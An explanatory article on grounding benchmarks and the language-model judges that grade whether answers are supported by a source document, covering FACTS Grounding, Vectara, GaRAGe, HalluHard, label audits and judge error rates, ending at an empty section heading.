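# Grounding benchmarks: how panels of model judges grade whether an answer is supported by a source document, and where the grading fails

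## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded in a document?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often work from a text that the user supplies, such as a contract to explain or a report to summarise. Their answers usually read well, but some contain statements that the text doesn't support. A grounding benchmark is a test of how often this happens. It pairs documents with requests about them, collects a model's answers, and checks whether the document supports everything in each answer. Other language models do most of the checking, so the scores depend on how well those models can tell supported answers from unsupported ones.

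The answer in such a test must be based only on a given document, called the *source document*. An answer is *grounded* when the source document supports every claim in it that needs support. A *claim* is any single statement that a reader could check against the document. Under the usual rule, a whole answer fails if one claim lacks the support it needs. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding, uses this rule. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the rule but changed the benchmark's judges.

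### Grounding and truth

Whether a claim is grounded is a separate question from whether it is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a collection of question-and-answer conversations. The question was which musical contains the song "You'll Never Walk Alone", and the reference answer was *Carousel*, by Rodgers and Hammerstein, with the year 1945. The year is right, but the source passage doesn't give it, so the annotators marked the answer as not fully supported.

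Conversely, an answer can be grounded but false if the source document is wrong. For example, a leaflet may give the wrong opening date for a museum, and an answer may repeat it. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to disregard whether the source was correct or trustworthy, because they thought source quality needed a separate evaluation. They regard checking a text against a known source as necessary but not sufficient for quality.

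The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse a grounded answer with a true one. Jacovi and colleagues call a grounded answer "accurate" and the benchmark's result a "factuality score", although they restrict the benchmark to factuality relative to a given document and exclude world knowledge. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) goes further and uses Wikipedia pages as its standard for whether a claim is factual at all. It lists as a limitation that a model can produce correct claims that the relevant page doesn't contain.

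### Entailment and attribution

The idea of grounding has two roots in earlier research on language. The older is textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text can be inferred from another. In linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B only if B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) recounts that researchers who built test sets for computers used a looser definition: a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This inference can draw on common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive. It can also involve arithmetic. In one test item from the 1990s, a firm sold 3,000 more computers than a rival that sold exactly 2,500, and the correct response is that the firm sold 5,500. A true hypothesis still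 has to follow from the text. "Boris Becker is a Wimbledon champion" is true, but it does not follow from a sentence describing Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany.

Grounding also has roots in work on attribution. Rashkin and colleagues proposed a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, which tests whether a source *P* supports a statement *s* by asking whether a generic listener would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". In conversation, an answer may be incomplete on its own. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked until someone works out who "he" is and what time the answer refers to. Annotators therefore first expand the answer into the full statement it conveys in context ("George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released") and then apply the test to that statement. They must expand it without using the source, because readers who can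 see the source tend to fill in the gaps in a vague answer unconsciously.

Current benchmarks draw on both traditions. Jacovi and colleagues take their notion of grounding from the attribution framework, and their instructions to judges refer to sentences that the document entails.

### Four labels and a worked example

Under one of those sets of instructions, each sentence of an answer gets one of four labels. A sentence is *supported* if the document entails it, *contradicted* if the document shows it to be false, and *unsupported* if the document does neither. Sentences such as greetings, questions and disclaimers are labeled *needs no support*. Either a contradicted or an unsupported sentence makes the answer ungrounded.

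Take a source document of three sentences:

> The clinic opened in 2019. In 2023 it treated 1,200 patients, of whom 300 were children. It closes on public holidays.

| Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A quarter of the patients in 2023 were children." | Supported | 300 ÷ 1,200 = 0.25 |
| "The clinic treated 1,200 adults in 2023." | Contradicted | 1,200 is the total; without the 300 children, 900 remain |
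| "The clinic treated 1,200 patients in 2023, as demand for care rose." | Unsupported | The document has no earlier figure and nothing about demand |
| "The clinic opened in 2019, the year before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic." | Unsupported | True, but the pandemic is not in the document |

The answer about adults would pass a crude check because the figure 1,200 appears in the document. The answer about demand is harder to catch because its figure and year are correct, and the invented part is a short explanation of the kind that reports on clinics often contain. Rashkin and colleagues warned their annotators that fluent answers may hide slight inaccuracies and told them to read as if proofreading. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) included almost the same warning in their instructions for a model judge in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.

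### Where the definition is unclear

The clinic answers are fairly clear-cut. Benchmarks have different rules for several less clear kinds of statement, so the same answer can pass on one benchmark and fail on another.

Partial support is the most common of these. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a source that gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and an answer that gives "late 1904". They fail the answer because it is not fully attributable to the source. Thakur and colleagues, who evaluated systems that cite passages for each sentence they write, used a three-level scale on which partial support gets half the credit of full support. People and model judges often disagree about the middle level. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) is more lenient still. In its method, the judge is prompted to be generous and to count a claim as supported if the document establishes the claim's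 core assertion. The clinic answer about rising demand would score zero under the strict rule and a half on the three-level scale. It might well pass under the generous prompt if the judge took the patient count to be the core assertion.

Inferring an answer from several sentences raises a different problem. The answer "a quarter" appears nowhere in the clinic document, yet few people would reject it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) classifies such sentences as implicitly supported, meaning that the document logically implies the sentence, but some event, relation or state in it has no equivalent in the text. Of the 2,044 sentences the paper collected from model-written summaries, 61% were explicitly supported and 13% implicitly. Arithmetic is the easiest kind of implicit support to judge, since everyone gets the same result. *When to Remember, When to Abstain*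 (2026), a paper on what AI agents should remember about their users, also accepts conclusions that an ordinary reader would draw from several independent signals, though not from a single weak one. If the clinic's document also listed a playroom and a weekly session for new parents, the claim that the clinic caters to families would probably pass under that rule. Jacovi and colleagues allow a judge to combine several excerpts but require "straightforward, indisputable evidence", so a judge that follows them closely could reject the same claim.

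Whether a document supports an answer can also depend on background knowledge. "The clinic is closed on Christmas Day" follows from the document only for a reader who knows that Christmas Day is a public holiday, which depends on the country. Jacovi and colleagues permit world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial", which leaves the judge to decide what counts as trivial. Ding and colleagues think that this undefined boundary is the main source of inconsistent labels. In their example, a news story describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and a summary states that he has won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would consider this a paraphrase because Masters winners receive a green jacket, but other readers would think the summary had added a fact. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "out-dependent", meaning that the document implies them only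 when combined with outside knowledge. About 9% of their sentences received this label. The clinic answer about the pandemic would receive it too, whereas a strict grounding benchmark would fail that answer.

Advice and opinions are hard to test for support. Rashkin and colleagues exclude commands and requests, because "According to the document, call ahead" is not a statement that anyone can affirm. The frameworks conflict on opinions. Jacovi and colleagues list them among the sentences that need no support, while Rashkin and colleagues fail an answer that calls Louis XIV "a very good person", since the source contains no such verdict. Advice also often contains a factual claim. "Avoid public holidays" is safe for the clinic, but "Book early, because the clinic is always full" includes a claim that the document does not support, and a judge that treats the whole sentence as advice will miss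 it.

The last difficulty is checking a claim that the document leaves something out. "The document does not give the number of doctors" is correct and useful, but no excerpt can prove it, so the judge has to read the whole document to confirm it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing judges, treats such a statement as the right response when the source cannot answer a question, and an invented answer as a flaw. Such a claim can also be false. "The document does not show how many adults the clinic treated" is wrong, because subtraction gives 900. *RankJudge* treats that kind of error as a different flaw, an unnecessary refusal.

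### Why models do the grading, and how they err

People could in principle apply all these rules, and researchers test other grading methods against human judgments, but human grading is slow. Near the end of the study by Rashkin and colleagues, when the annotators were well practiced, rating one summary of a news article took 264 seconds on average, and five people rated each summary. At that pace, grading one model's answers to the 1,719 prompts in FACTS Grounding would take about 630 hours of human work, and each new model would require the same work again. Thakur and colleagues had human assessors from a US government institute and still had to limit them to 36 topics and to the first passage cited for each sentence.

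A *judge* is a language model that receives a source document, an answer and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict on whether the answer is grounded. Two or more judges whose verdicts are combined into one result form a *panel*. Researchers test a judge on a *validation set*, a collection of answers with *human labels*, which record whether people decided each answer was grounded. The verdict and the label can each be "grounded" or "not grounded", so there are four possible outcomes for each answer.

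| | Judge passes the answer | Judge rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Human label: grounded** | Correct pass | False reject |
| **Human label: ungrounded** | False accept | Correct rejection |

The *false-accept rate* is the share of ungrounded answers that the judge passes, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of grounded answers that it rejects. Each rate is calculated within its own row of the table, which matters when one row is much larger than the other. Suppose a validation set holds 80 grounded answers and 20 ungrounded ones, and a judge rejects 4 of the grounded answers and passes 8 of the ungrounded ones. The judge is right on 88 of the 100 answers and has a false-reject rate of only 5%, but its false-accept rate is 40%.

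Papers name these rates in opposite ways, depending on what they count as a "positive". For Jacovi and colleagues, a positive is a grounded answer, so an ungrounded answer that the judge accepts is a false positive. Ding and colleagues test judges as detectors of unfaithful sentences, so an unfaithful sentence that the judge accepts is a false negative. They report that GPT-5 found 71% of the unfaithful sentences, excluding unclear cases, which is a false-accept rate of 29%.

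## How is a grounding benchmark built?

Before judges can grade answers, a benchmark's developers have to choose documents, write requests about them and decide which kinds of request to exclude. These choices affect how hard the test is and how far its results apply to other documents. Jacovi and colleagues describe their choices for FACTS Grounding in some detail. Those choices still matter because Cheng and colleagues kept the same prompts when they updated the benchmark in December 2025.

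### The FACTS Grounding dataset

Each example has a source document, a user request and a system instruction, a general order given to the model along with the request. The documents come from the web, and some are collections of reviews. Outside raters wrote the requests, aiming for tasks that need a long input and a long answer. The system instruction restricts the model to the document. A typical one reads "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." Some also set format rules. One requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, for a request that only asks which famous economists the document mentions.

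The researchers then checked every example by hand and removed trivial requests, creative-writing tasks and PDFs whose scanned text was unreadable, which left 1,719 examples. According to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), 29% of the examples are medical, 22% legal, 19% about the internet and technology, 18% financial and 11% about retail. Finding facts accounts for 32% of the tasks, and finding and summarising material for another 30%. The rest include explanations, comparisons, and lists of pros and cons.

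The longest documents have 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which Google DeepMind puts at roughly 20,000 words. The average document has 2,500 tokens, or about 1,600 words at the same ratio, which is closer to a long news article than to a commercial contract. Most of the test therefore uses documents that a person could read in a few minutes.

The raters had instructions to avoid requests that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, as well as questions about a text's tone or its author's intentions. Google DeepMind explains that such requests might call for advanced reasoning in addition to grounding. Excluding them makes failures easier to interpret. A benchmark that penalised a model for adding up a column of figures incorrectly, for example, would be measuring arithmetic as well as grounding. But people who work with financial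 reports often need calculations, and people who work with contracts often need to know how a clause applies to their case. Over half the examples are medical or legal, yet none should require a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can find and restate what a fairly short document contains than that it can analyse one.

### Documents that models saw in training

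The documents come from the public web, so the models under test have probably seen many of them in training. Jacovi and colleagues give three reasons why this does not make the benchmark invalid. First, the requests and instructions are new. Second, an answer fails if it brings in outside knowledge, and training on web text does not teach a model to restrict itself to one document. Third, all the leading models have trained on large amounts of web text, so the comparison is fair.

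The point about new requests is the most convincing, but it has weakened with time. Google DeepMind published 860 of the examples in December 2024, and models trained since then may have seen them. It kept the other 859 private for this reason, and the leaderboard averages the two halves. A model that scores much higher on the public half might have trained on it, but this is only a rough check. In the launch results, when the prompts had only just come out, Claude 3.5 Haiku already scored about seven points higher on the public half, averaged over the judges. For seven of the nine models, the gap was about two points or less.

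The argument about outside knowledge leaves out models that remember the document itself. Such a model can repeat the document's contents without reading the supplied copy closely, and a judge will correctly mark the answer as grounded. Memory would not help it with a company's internal files, so scores on web documents may overstate how well models handle private ones. The scores alone don't show by how much.

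Equal exposure is the least persuasive of the three. Models differ in their training data and cutoff dates, as Cheng and colleagues themselves point out in explaining the design of a separate web search test. Even equal exposure would protect only the ranking, since all the scores could still be too high.

### What other benchmarks fix and leave free

Other benchmarks give models less or more freedom than FACTS Grounding does. Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard for summaries. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro et al., 2025) tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant passages and passes them to a model along with the question. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) provides no source and requires the model to cite its own sources.

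| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it can choose | Grader | Unit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | One document and a specific request | Content and length of the answer | Panel of prompted judges | Whole answers |
| Vectara | One article and a standard request for a summary | Content, up to a length limit | Trained classifier | Whole summaries |
| GaRAGe | A question and about 15 passages | Which passages to use, and whether to decline | One prompted judge | Whole answers |
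| HalluHard | A question | Which sources to cite | One prompted judge with web search | Single claims (whole answers for coding) |

Vectara prompts models to summarise each article in no more than 20% of its length, using only the article. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not infer," which, read strictly, would rule out the clinic answer that a quarter of the patients were children. A standard prompt makes models easier to compare but covers only one task. When models decline to summarise an article, Vectara leaves these refusals out of its error rate and reports them separately, so readers can see whether a model achieved a low rate by avoiding difficult articles.

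The original Vectara dataset had 1,000 articles, and the best models' scores eventually clustered near the top. The current one has more than 7,700 articles, in ten subject areas and up to 32,000 tokens long. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Models consistently had higher error rates on the complex articles, and error rates generally rose with length. FACTS Grounding uses mostly short documents and simple requests, so it is probably easier than much office work.

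Vectara's grader, HHEM, is a classifier, a model trained specifically to detect unsupported text. It scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. According to dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, the version in use is HHEM-2.3 and the latest update dates from May 2026. Jacovi and colleagues criticise specialised classifiers because they either handle only short texts or cannot do the reasoning that some checks require. Outsiders cannot reproduce the scores, because the articles are not public and the open version of HHEM may give different results from the commercial one. Vectara also sells HHEM, so it has an interest in the grader's reputation. A second Vectara leaderboard uses a prompted judge instead. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) attributes this design to limitations in existing detectors, and gives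 the judge human-annotated examples of hallucinations.

A search usually returns some passages that are irrelevant or out of date, and an answer that repeats them can be grounded but useless. GaRAGe addresses this problem, which FACTS Grounding avoids by supplying a single relevant document. Sorodoc and colleagues object that FACTS Grounding and similar tests check answers against text whose quality nobody has labeled.

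GaRAGe used a language model to plan web searches and combine the results into 2,366 questions. Professional annotators then labeled more than 35,000 passages from the web and from four collections that stand in for private data, including Enron emails and financial filings. About 31% of the passages helped answer the question, 26% were merely related and 27% were irrelevant. Most of the rest were outdated or had an unknown status. The annotators also wrote an answer to each question, with citations. With these labels, a judge can check a model's answer against all the passages or only against the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers passed 68% of the time by the first method and 52% by the second, which means many of its supported answers drew on passages it should have ignored.

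For 427 of the questions, the annotators decided that the passages did not contain enough information, and the right response was to say so. GPT-4o did best on these questions but declined to answer only 31% of the time. FACTS Grounding has no such questions because its raters wrote requests that the document could answer, so it gives little indication of what a model does when the document doesn't contain the answer.

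Annotators also checked a sample of 300 human-written answers in GaRAGe and found support for 97% of the 2,340 claims in them, which leaves about 70 unsupported. If each of these were in a different answer, 23% of the answers would fail under the rule that one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. So even careful professionals might not score close to 100% on a strict benchmark.

The strongest models in GaRAGe scored over ten points lower on questions about the private collections than on web questions. This gap doesn't clearly show how models cope with unfamiliar text, because the searches also worked less well on the private collections. Only 48% of the passages for Enron questions were relevant, compared with 86% for general web questions. The Enron emails are also public, so they may well be in the models' training data. Sorodoc and colleagues list the restriction to English as a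 limitation. The examples that Jacovi and colleagues print are also in English, and neither set of results is much of a guide to documents in other languages.

HalluHard has 950 starting questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside coding, the judge extracts claims from the answers and checks whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper on the question set SimpleQA but said that the set covered time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA only includes questions whose answers should not change over time. Checking only that sources exist would miss most errors, because real sources that did not support the claim were much more common than invented ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research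 questions with web search, 7% of its claims had a faulty reference and 29.5% had content that the source did not support.

This freedom makes grading harder. The judge can download whole papers, but a search step selects the most relevant blocks, up to about 1,500 words in total, and the judge normally grades the claim against those. A correct claim could fail if its support is elsewhere in the paper. Testing the judge is also slow. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and label just over 120 claims from ten answers, all to research questions, so the test provides little evidence that the judge is reliable on law or medicine.

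HalluHard's rates are not comparable with those of FACTS Grounding, because HalluHard counts individual claims and FACTS Grounding grades whole answers. Suppose that 10% of a model's claims are unsupported and that the errors are independent. An answer with ten claims would then have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of being fully grounded. If all its answers were that length, the model would have an error rate of 10% on HalluHard and 65% on FACTS Grounding.

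Fan and colleagues also question whether benchmarks that supply a document measure hallucination at all. They believe such tests depend heavily on whether a model obeys the instruction to use only that document. For example, the clinic answer that mentioned the pandemic contained nothing made up, yet it would fail. The objection is fair when a grounding score is read as a rate of fabrication. It matters less to someone who needs a contract summarized with nothing added, because that task requires the model to obey the instruction.

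### Benchmarks that test the graders

All four benchmarks rank the models that write answers. Other benchmarks rank the graders by how well their verdicts match human labels on a fixed set of documents and claims.

LLM-AggreFact is a large collection of this type, with about 59,700 rows in the public copy listed in *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact*. Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled it from ten existing datasets for *MiniCheck* (2024), which also introduced a family of small, cheap graders. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks graders on the collection and has since added another dataset. The documents include news, interviews and scientific text. Most of the claims come from language models, and nobody planted errors in them, so the mistakes are realistic. However, the labeling rules differ from one dataset to another.

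*CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) tests harder reasoning with claims converted from datasets designed for other purposes, such as answering questions about financial tables. In general, a question and its correct answer can be rewritten as a supported claim, and a wrong answer can be used to make an unsupported one. The researchers then selected difficult examples and checked the data by hand for label errors. CoverBench contains much of the reasoning that FACTS Grounding leaves out, but converted claims may not resemble the mistakes models make when writing freely.

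FaithBench has human labels on model-written summaries of passages from Vectara's original leaderboard. Its annotators sorted hallucinations into three categories. A hallucination was benign if common sense, logic or world knowledge supported it and a reader would find it acceptable, questionable if people might reasonably disagree, and unwanted if it contradicted the passage or nothing supported it. The clinic answer about the pandemic would probably be benign. Anyone who uses these labels to test a judge that only outputs yes or no has to decide whether benign and questionable cases count as supported, and the judge's measured error rate will depend on that decision.

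### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Human labels in these datasets are often wrong or open to dispute. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited items from 14 datasets (11 from LLM-AggreFact, plus CoverBench and two others). They first removed statements that made no sense on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and statements copied almost word for word from the document. That left 1,749 items, about half labeled as supported.

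Four language models then judged every item. On 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three more judges examined the dissenting model's reasoning and kept only the cases where it was complete, coherent and sound. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344 remaining cases and concluded that the model was wrong in 68, the original label was wrong in 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous. Of the 1,749 items, 6.7% had a wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous.

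The true figures could be higher, because the audit could not find an error if all four models agreed with the wrong label. They could also be lower, because the annotators were assessing a model's argument, and a persuasive argument may have swayed them. The annotators agreed on only 52% of the cases at first, and it took a second round to separate careless mistakes from real ambiguity.

Missing context caused 38% of the ambiguous cases, and vague or ambiguous wording caused 30%. Another 20% depended on background knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Rounding caused most of the others, for example when 1,000.3 in the document became 1,000 in the claim. Of the 265 items from CoverBench, 27 were ambiguous, even though its developers had checked it manually, compared with only one of the 90 items from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Seo and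 colleagues also found duplicates in CoverBench.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the graders. A small MiniCheck model fell from second place to fifth, behind larger models including OpenAI's o1. Part of this change may come from the audit's method. An item could be corrected or removed only if one of four large general-purpose models disagreed with its label, so the revised dataset probably favours models that reason similarly. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them. Label errors can also be studied with TRIVIA+, a newer dataset that includes versions with deliberately wrong labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which introduced it, reports that such errors hurt detectors' performance.

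Most of the corrections by Seo and colleagues changed "unsupported" to "supported". In one set of news summaries, correcting the labels and removing ambiguous items reduced the number of unsupported items from 47 to 21. When supported answers are mislabeled as unsupported, judges that pass them look too lenient. In the earlier example of a validation set with 20 ungrounded answers, the judge passed 8, a false-accept rate of 40%. If 3 of those 8 were in fact grounded, its real rate was 5 out of 17, or 29%. Outsiders cannot check for such errors in the validation sets behind FACTS Grounding's judges, because Google keeps those sets private.

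## How does one judge reach a verdict, and how often is it wrong?

A judge's error rate depends on both the model and its instructions. When Google tested judges for FACTS Grounding, GPT-4o passed 98% of the ungrounded answers under one set of instructions and 18% under another. The stricter instructions also made it reject 39% of the grounded answers.

### Kinds of judge

Trained classifiers, such as Vectara's HHEM, score how well a passage supports a statement. They give no explanation, but they are usually small and cheap and can run on an organization's own computers. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a self-hosted AI system for research groups that uses a small version of MiniCheck, because an outside judge would have to see the group's questions and answers. A classifier that works well on one kind of answer can be fairly poor on another. The system's developers tested theirs on 120 answers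 from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated parts of model-written text. On question answering it had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a random grounded answer scored higher than a random ungrounded one 95% of the time. On RAGTruth's other two tasks, summarizing and turning data into text, the figures were only 0.71 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance.

Several companies released *decision models* in 2026. These also return a label and a probability instead of text, but they can handle any question with a fixed set of possible answers. Their main attraction is their low price. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), judging 2,675 RAGTruth answers cost 9 cents with Perplexity's decision model and $11 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model.

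FACTS Grounding uses prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models with written instructions. Under the simplest instructions, the judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", usually after some reasoning. More detailed instructions make the judge label every sentence and quote the evidence for each label. This takes longer, but a person can then see which sentence caused an answer to fail and check the quotation.

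### The clinic example, sentence by sentence

Jacovi and colleagues call their main sentence-by-sentence template "JSON", after the structured text format in which the judge replies. For each sentence the judge writes out the sentence, a label, a short reason and, where the label requires it, an excerpt from the document. Suppose a model has this to say about the clinic document from the first section:

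> The clinic opened in 2019. In 2023 it treated 1,200 adults, and a quarter of its patients were children. Demand for care was rising.

A judge that follows the template correctly would return something like this:

| Sentence | Label | Excerpt | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 2019. | Supported | "The clinic opened in 2019." | Stated directly |
| A quarter of its patients in 2023 were children. | Supported | "In 2023 it treated 1,200 patients, of whom 300 were children." | 300 is a quarter of 1,200 |
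| It treated 1,200 adults that year. | Contradicted | "In 2023 it treated 1,200 patients, of whom 300 were children." | The 1,200 includes children |
| Demand for care was rising. | Unsupported | None | The document does not mention demand |
| Let me know if you need anything else! | Needs no support | None | A closing courtesy |

Either the sentence about adults or the one about demand is enough to fail the answer.

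The template requires the excerpt to fully entail the sentence. But the judge grades each sentence as a whole, so if a long sentence contains four facts and the excerpt supports only three, the judge has to detect the unsupported fact by itself.

One variant adds a second check. After labeling the sentences, the judge receives each one again with only the excerpt it quoted as evidence, and answers yes or no to whether the excerpt entails the sentence. This can catch excerpts that the judge wrongly accepted as proof. It can also reject supported sentences, because the excerpt is out of context. For example, the source may support "The clinic closes on public holidays", but if the excerpt is only "It closes on public holidays", nothing in it shows that "it" is the clinic.

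### One unsupported claim fails the whole answer

Under FACTS Grounding's rule, longer answers are more likely to fail, so a model that writes more can score lower than one with the same error rate per claim that writes less. If each claim has a 99% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of being fully grounded, and one with 50 claims has a 61% chance.

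The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of supported claims will wrongly fail 18% of fully grounded answers with 20 claims. It is less likely to pass an answer with several unsupported claims, because it only has to catch one. If it also misses 30% of unsupported claims, it will pass about 25% of 20-claim answers with one unsupported claim, but only about 8% of those with two. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

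The one-claim rule can be severe when combined with claim splitting, as a small test in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) shows. The test used RAGAS, a common tool whose faithfulness metric splits an answer into claims and reports the share that the source supports. Of the 20 answers tested, the author had judged 15 to contain an unsupported or added claim and 5 to be clean. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, so every clean answer would have failed under the one-claim rule. No lower pass mark would have separated the clean answers from the rest. Five clean answers are too few to estimate an error rate, and the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was small.

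People may not apply the rule consistently either. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four benchmarks in which each summary has a single human label. They had five open-weight models judge every sentence, then combined the verdicts either strictly, failing a summary for one bad sentence, or leniently, by taking the average. On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict verdict for all five models. On the other two, the average did better for three of the five.

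This pattern could have arisen because the models were flagging good sentences. To check, an annotator also reviewed a sample of summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. Of the 78 sentences reviewed, 61 were unfaithful. People often seem to accept a summary that is mostly right. When a strict judge catches an error the annotators missed, its correct rejection is counted as a false reject. The audit by Seo and colleagues, however, mostly found labels that were too strict, so measured error rates can be off in either direction, depending on the dataset.

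### What can go wrong when a judge splits an answer

Many judges split an answer into units smaller than sentences, called *atomic claims*, each with one piece of information. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) separates this into two steps. Decomposition breaks a sentence into parts, and decontextualization rewrites each part so that it makes sense without the original text. Similarly, the annotators for Rashkin and colleagues expanded incomplete answers before checking them.

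Mistakes in the rewriting can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one. If the splitter drops the year and writes "A quarter of the clinic's patients are children", a strict judge should reject the claim, because the document supports it only for 2023. The model that wrote the answer would then lose the point because of the splitter's mistake.

Splitting can also hide an error. Take the sentence "The clinic treated 300 children in 2023 because it closes on public holidays." A splitter may turn it into two claims, that the clinic treated 300 children in 2023 and that it closes on public holidays. The document supports both, so the sentence passes, and the judge never checks the invented connection between them. Leaving a sentence whole can cause errors too. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a recurring mistake in which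 a statement with several parts was not split and the judge passed it on evidence for only some of them.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes isolating facts and restoring their context as conflicting goals. Its method splits the claim to find evidence but scores that evidence against the full claim, so the verdict does not depend on a rewritten fragment. Some text also makes no checkable claim, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter that treats examples and hypotheticals as claims may penalize models unfairly. The "needs no support" label in the FACTS Grounding template should prevent some of these penalties.

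Whether splitting improves judging overall is unsettled. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence mixed because splitting improves accuracy but also adds noise. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report both effects in a system that checks the parts of each claim separately. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported multi-sentence news summaries, while a decision model that read each summary as a whole caught 21. Many of the extra ones it caught had a single wrong detail. But the system accepted only 71% of supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for the decision model, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or objected to a trivial missing detail. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system. The system also consults three models rather than one, so splitting only partly explains either result.

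### How FACTS Grounding chose its first judges

Jacovi and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o as judges. They ran each model with seven prompt templates on a private validation set and kept the template that gave it the highest macro-F1. Two of the seven were the JSON template and its double-check variant, and a third was a milder JSON version without the instruction to be very strict. In the fourth, the judge listed and labeled the sentences before giving a verdict, without quoting evidence. The fifth used a separate model call for each part of the answer. In the last two, the judge gave a single verdict, and one of these templates was named after the question set SimpleQA.

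Each cell below gives the false-accept rate and then the false-reject rate. Bold marks the chosen template.

| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 89% / 1% | 94% / 1% | 98% / 1% |
| Whole answer | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| Sentence list, then verdict | **45% / 11%** | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
| Separate call for each part | 21% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 65% / 10% |
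| JSON, milder | 47% / 31% | 69% / 4% | 53% / 12% |
| JSON | 34% / 35% | **56% / 5%** | **32% / 17%** |
| JSON with double-check | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |

When the judges gave one verdict on the whole answer, they passed most of the ungrounded answers, and Gemini and GPT-4o passed almost all of them. Every model did better when it had to go through the answer sentence by sentence, though the amount of improvement varied widely. The main JSON template had a false-accept rate 13 to 21 points lower than the milder version, but its false-reject rate was 1 to 6 points higher. The two versions also ask for different excerpts, so the stricter wording may not explain the whole difference. No template was best for all three models, so anyone who changes a benchmark's judge model has to test the prompts again.

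Jacovi and colleagues state that the set had 402 answers, with a ratio of grounded to ungrounded answers of 87 to 13. But their percentages fit 406 answers, 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded, which is a ratio of 85 to 15. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because so few of the answers are ungrounded. A judge that passed every answer would be right on 344 of the 406, or 84.7%, which is higher than both GPT-4o with its chosen template (80.5%) and Claude (83.5%).

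Macro-F1 avoids this by scoring the two classes separately and averaging the scores. GPT-4o correctly rejected 42 of the 62 ungrounded answers, a recall of 68%. It also rejected 59 grounded answers, so 42 of its 101 rejections were correct, a precision of 42%. F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, was 52% for ungrounded answers. It was 88% for grounded answers, which gives a macro-F1 of 70%. The judge that passes everything has an F1 of 92% on grounded answers and zero on ungrounded ones, for a macro-F1 of 46%.

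Macro-F1 still favored lenient judges in some cases. For Claude, separate calls for each part gave a false-accept rate of 21%, less than half that of the chosen template, but scored 1.4 points lower on macro-F1 because they produced more false rejects. Grounded answers outnumber ungrounded ones by more than five to one in this set, so a percentage point of false rejects adds more than five times as many wrong verdicts as a point of false accepts. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of grounded answers passed and the share of ungrounded answers rejected, weights the two rates equally and would have changed the chosen template for both Claude and Gemini.

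The published error rates are probably also somewhat too low, because Jacovi and colleagues used the same answers to pick the best of seven templates and to measure its errors.

### The judges since December 2025

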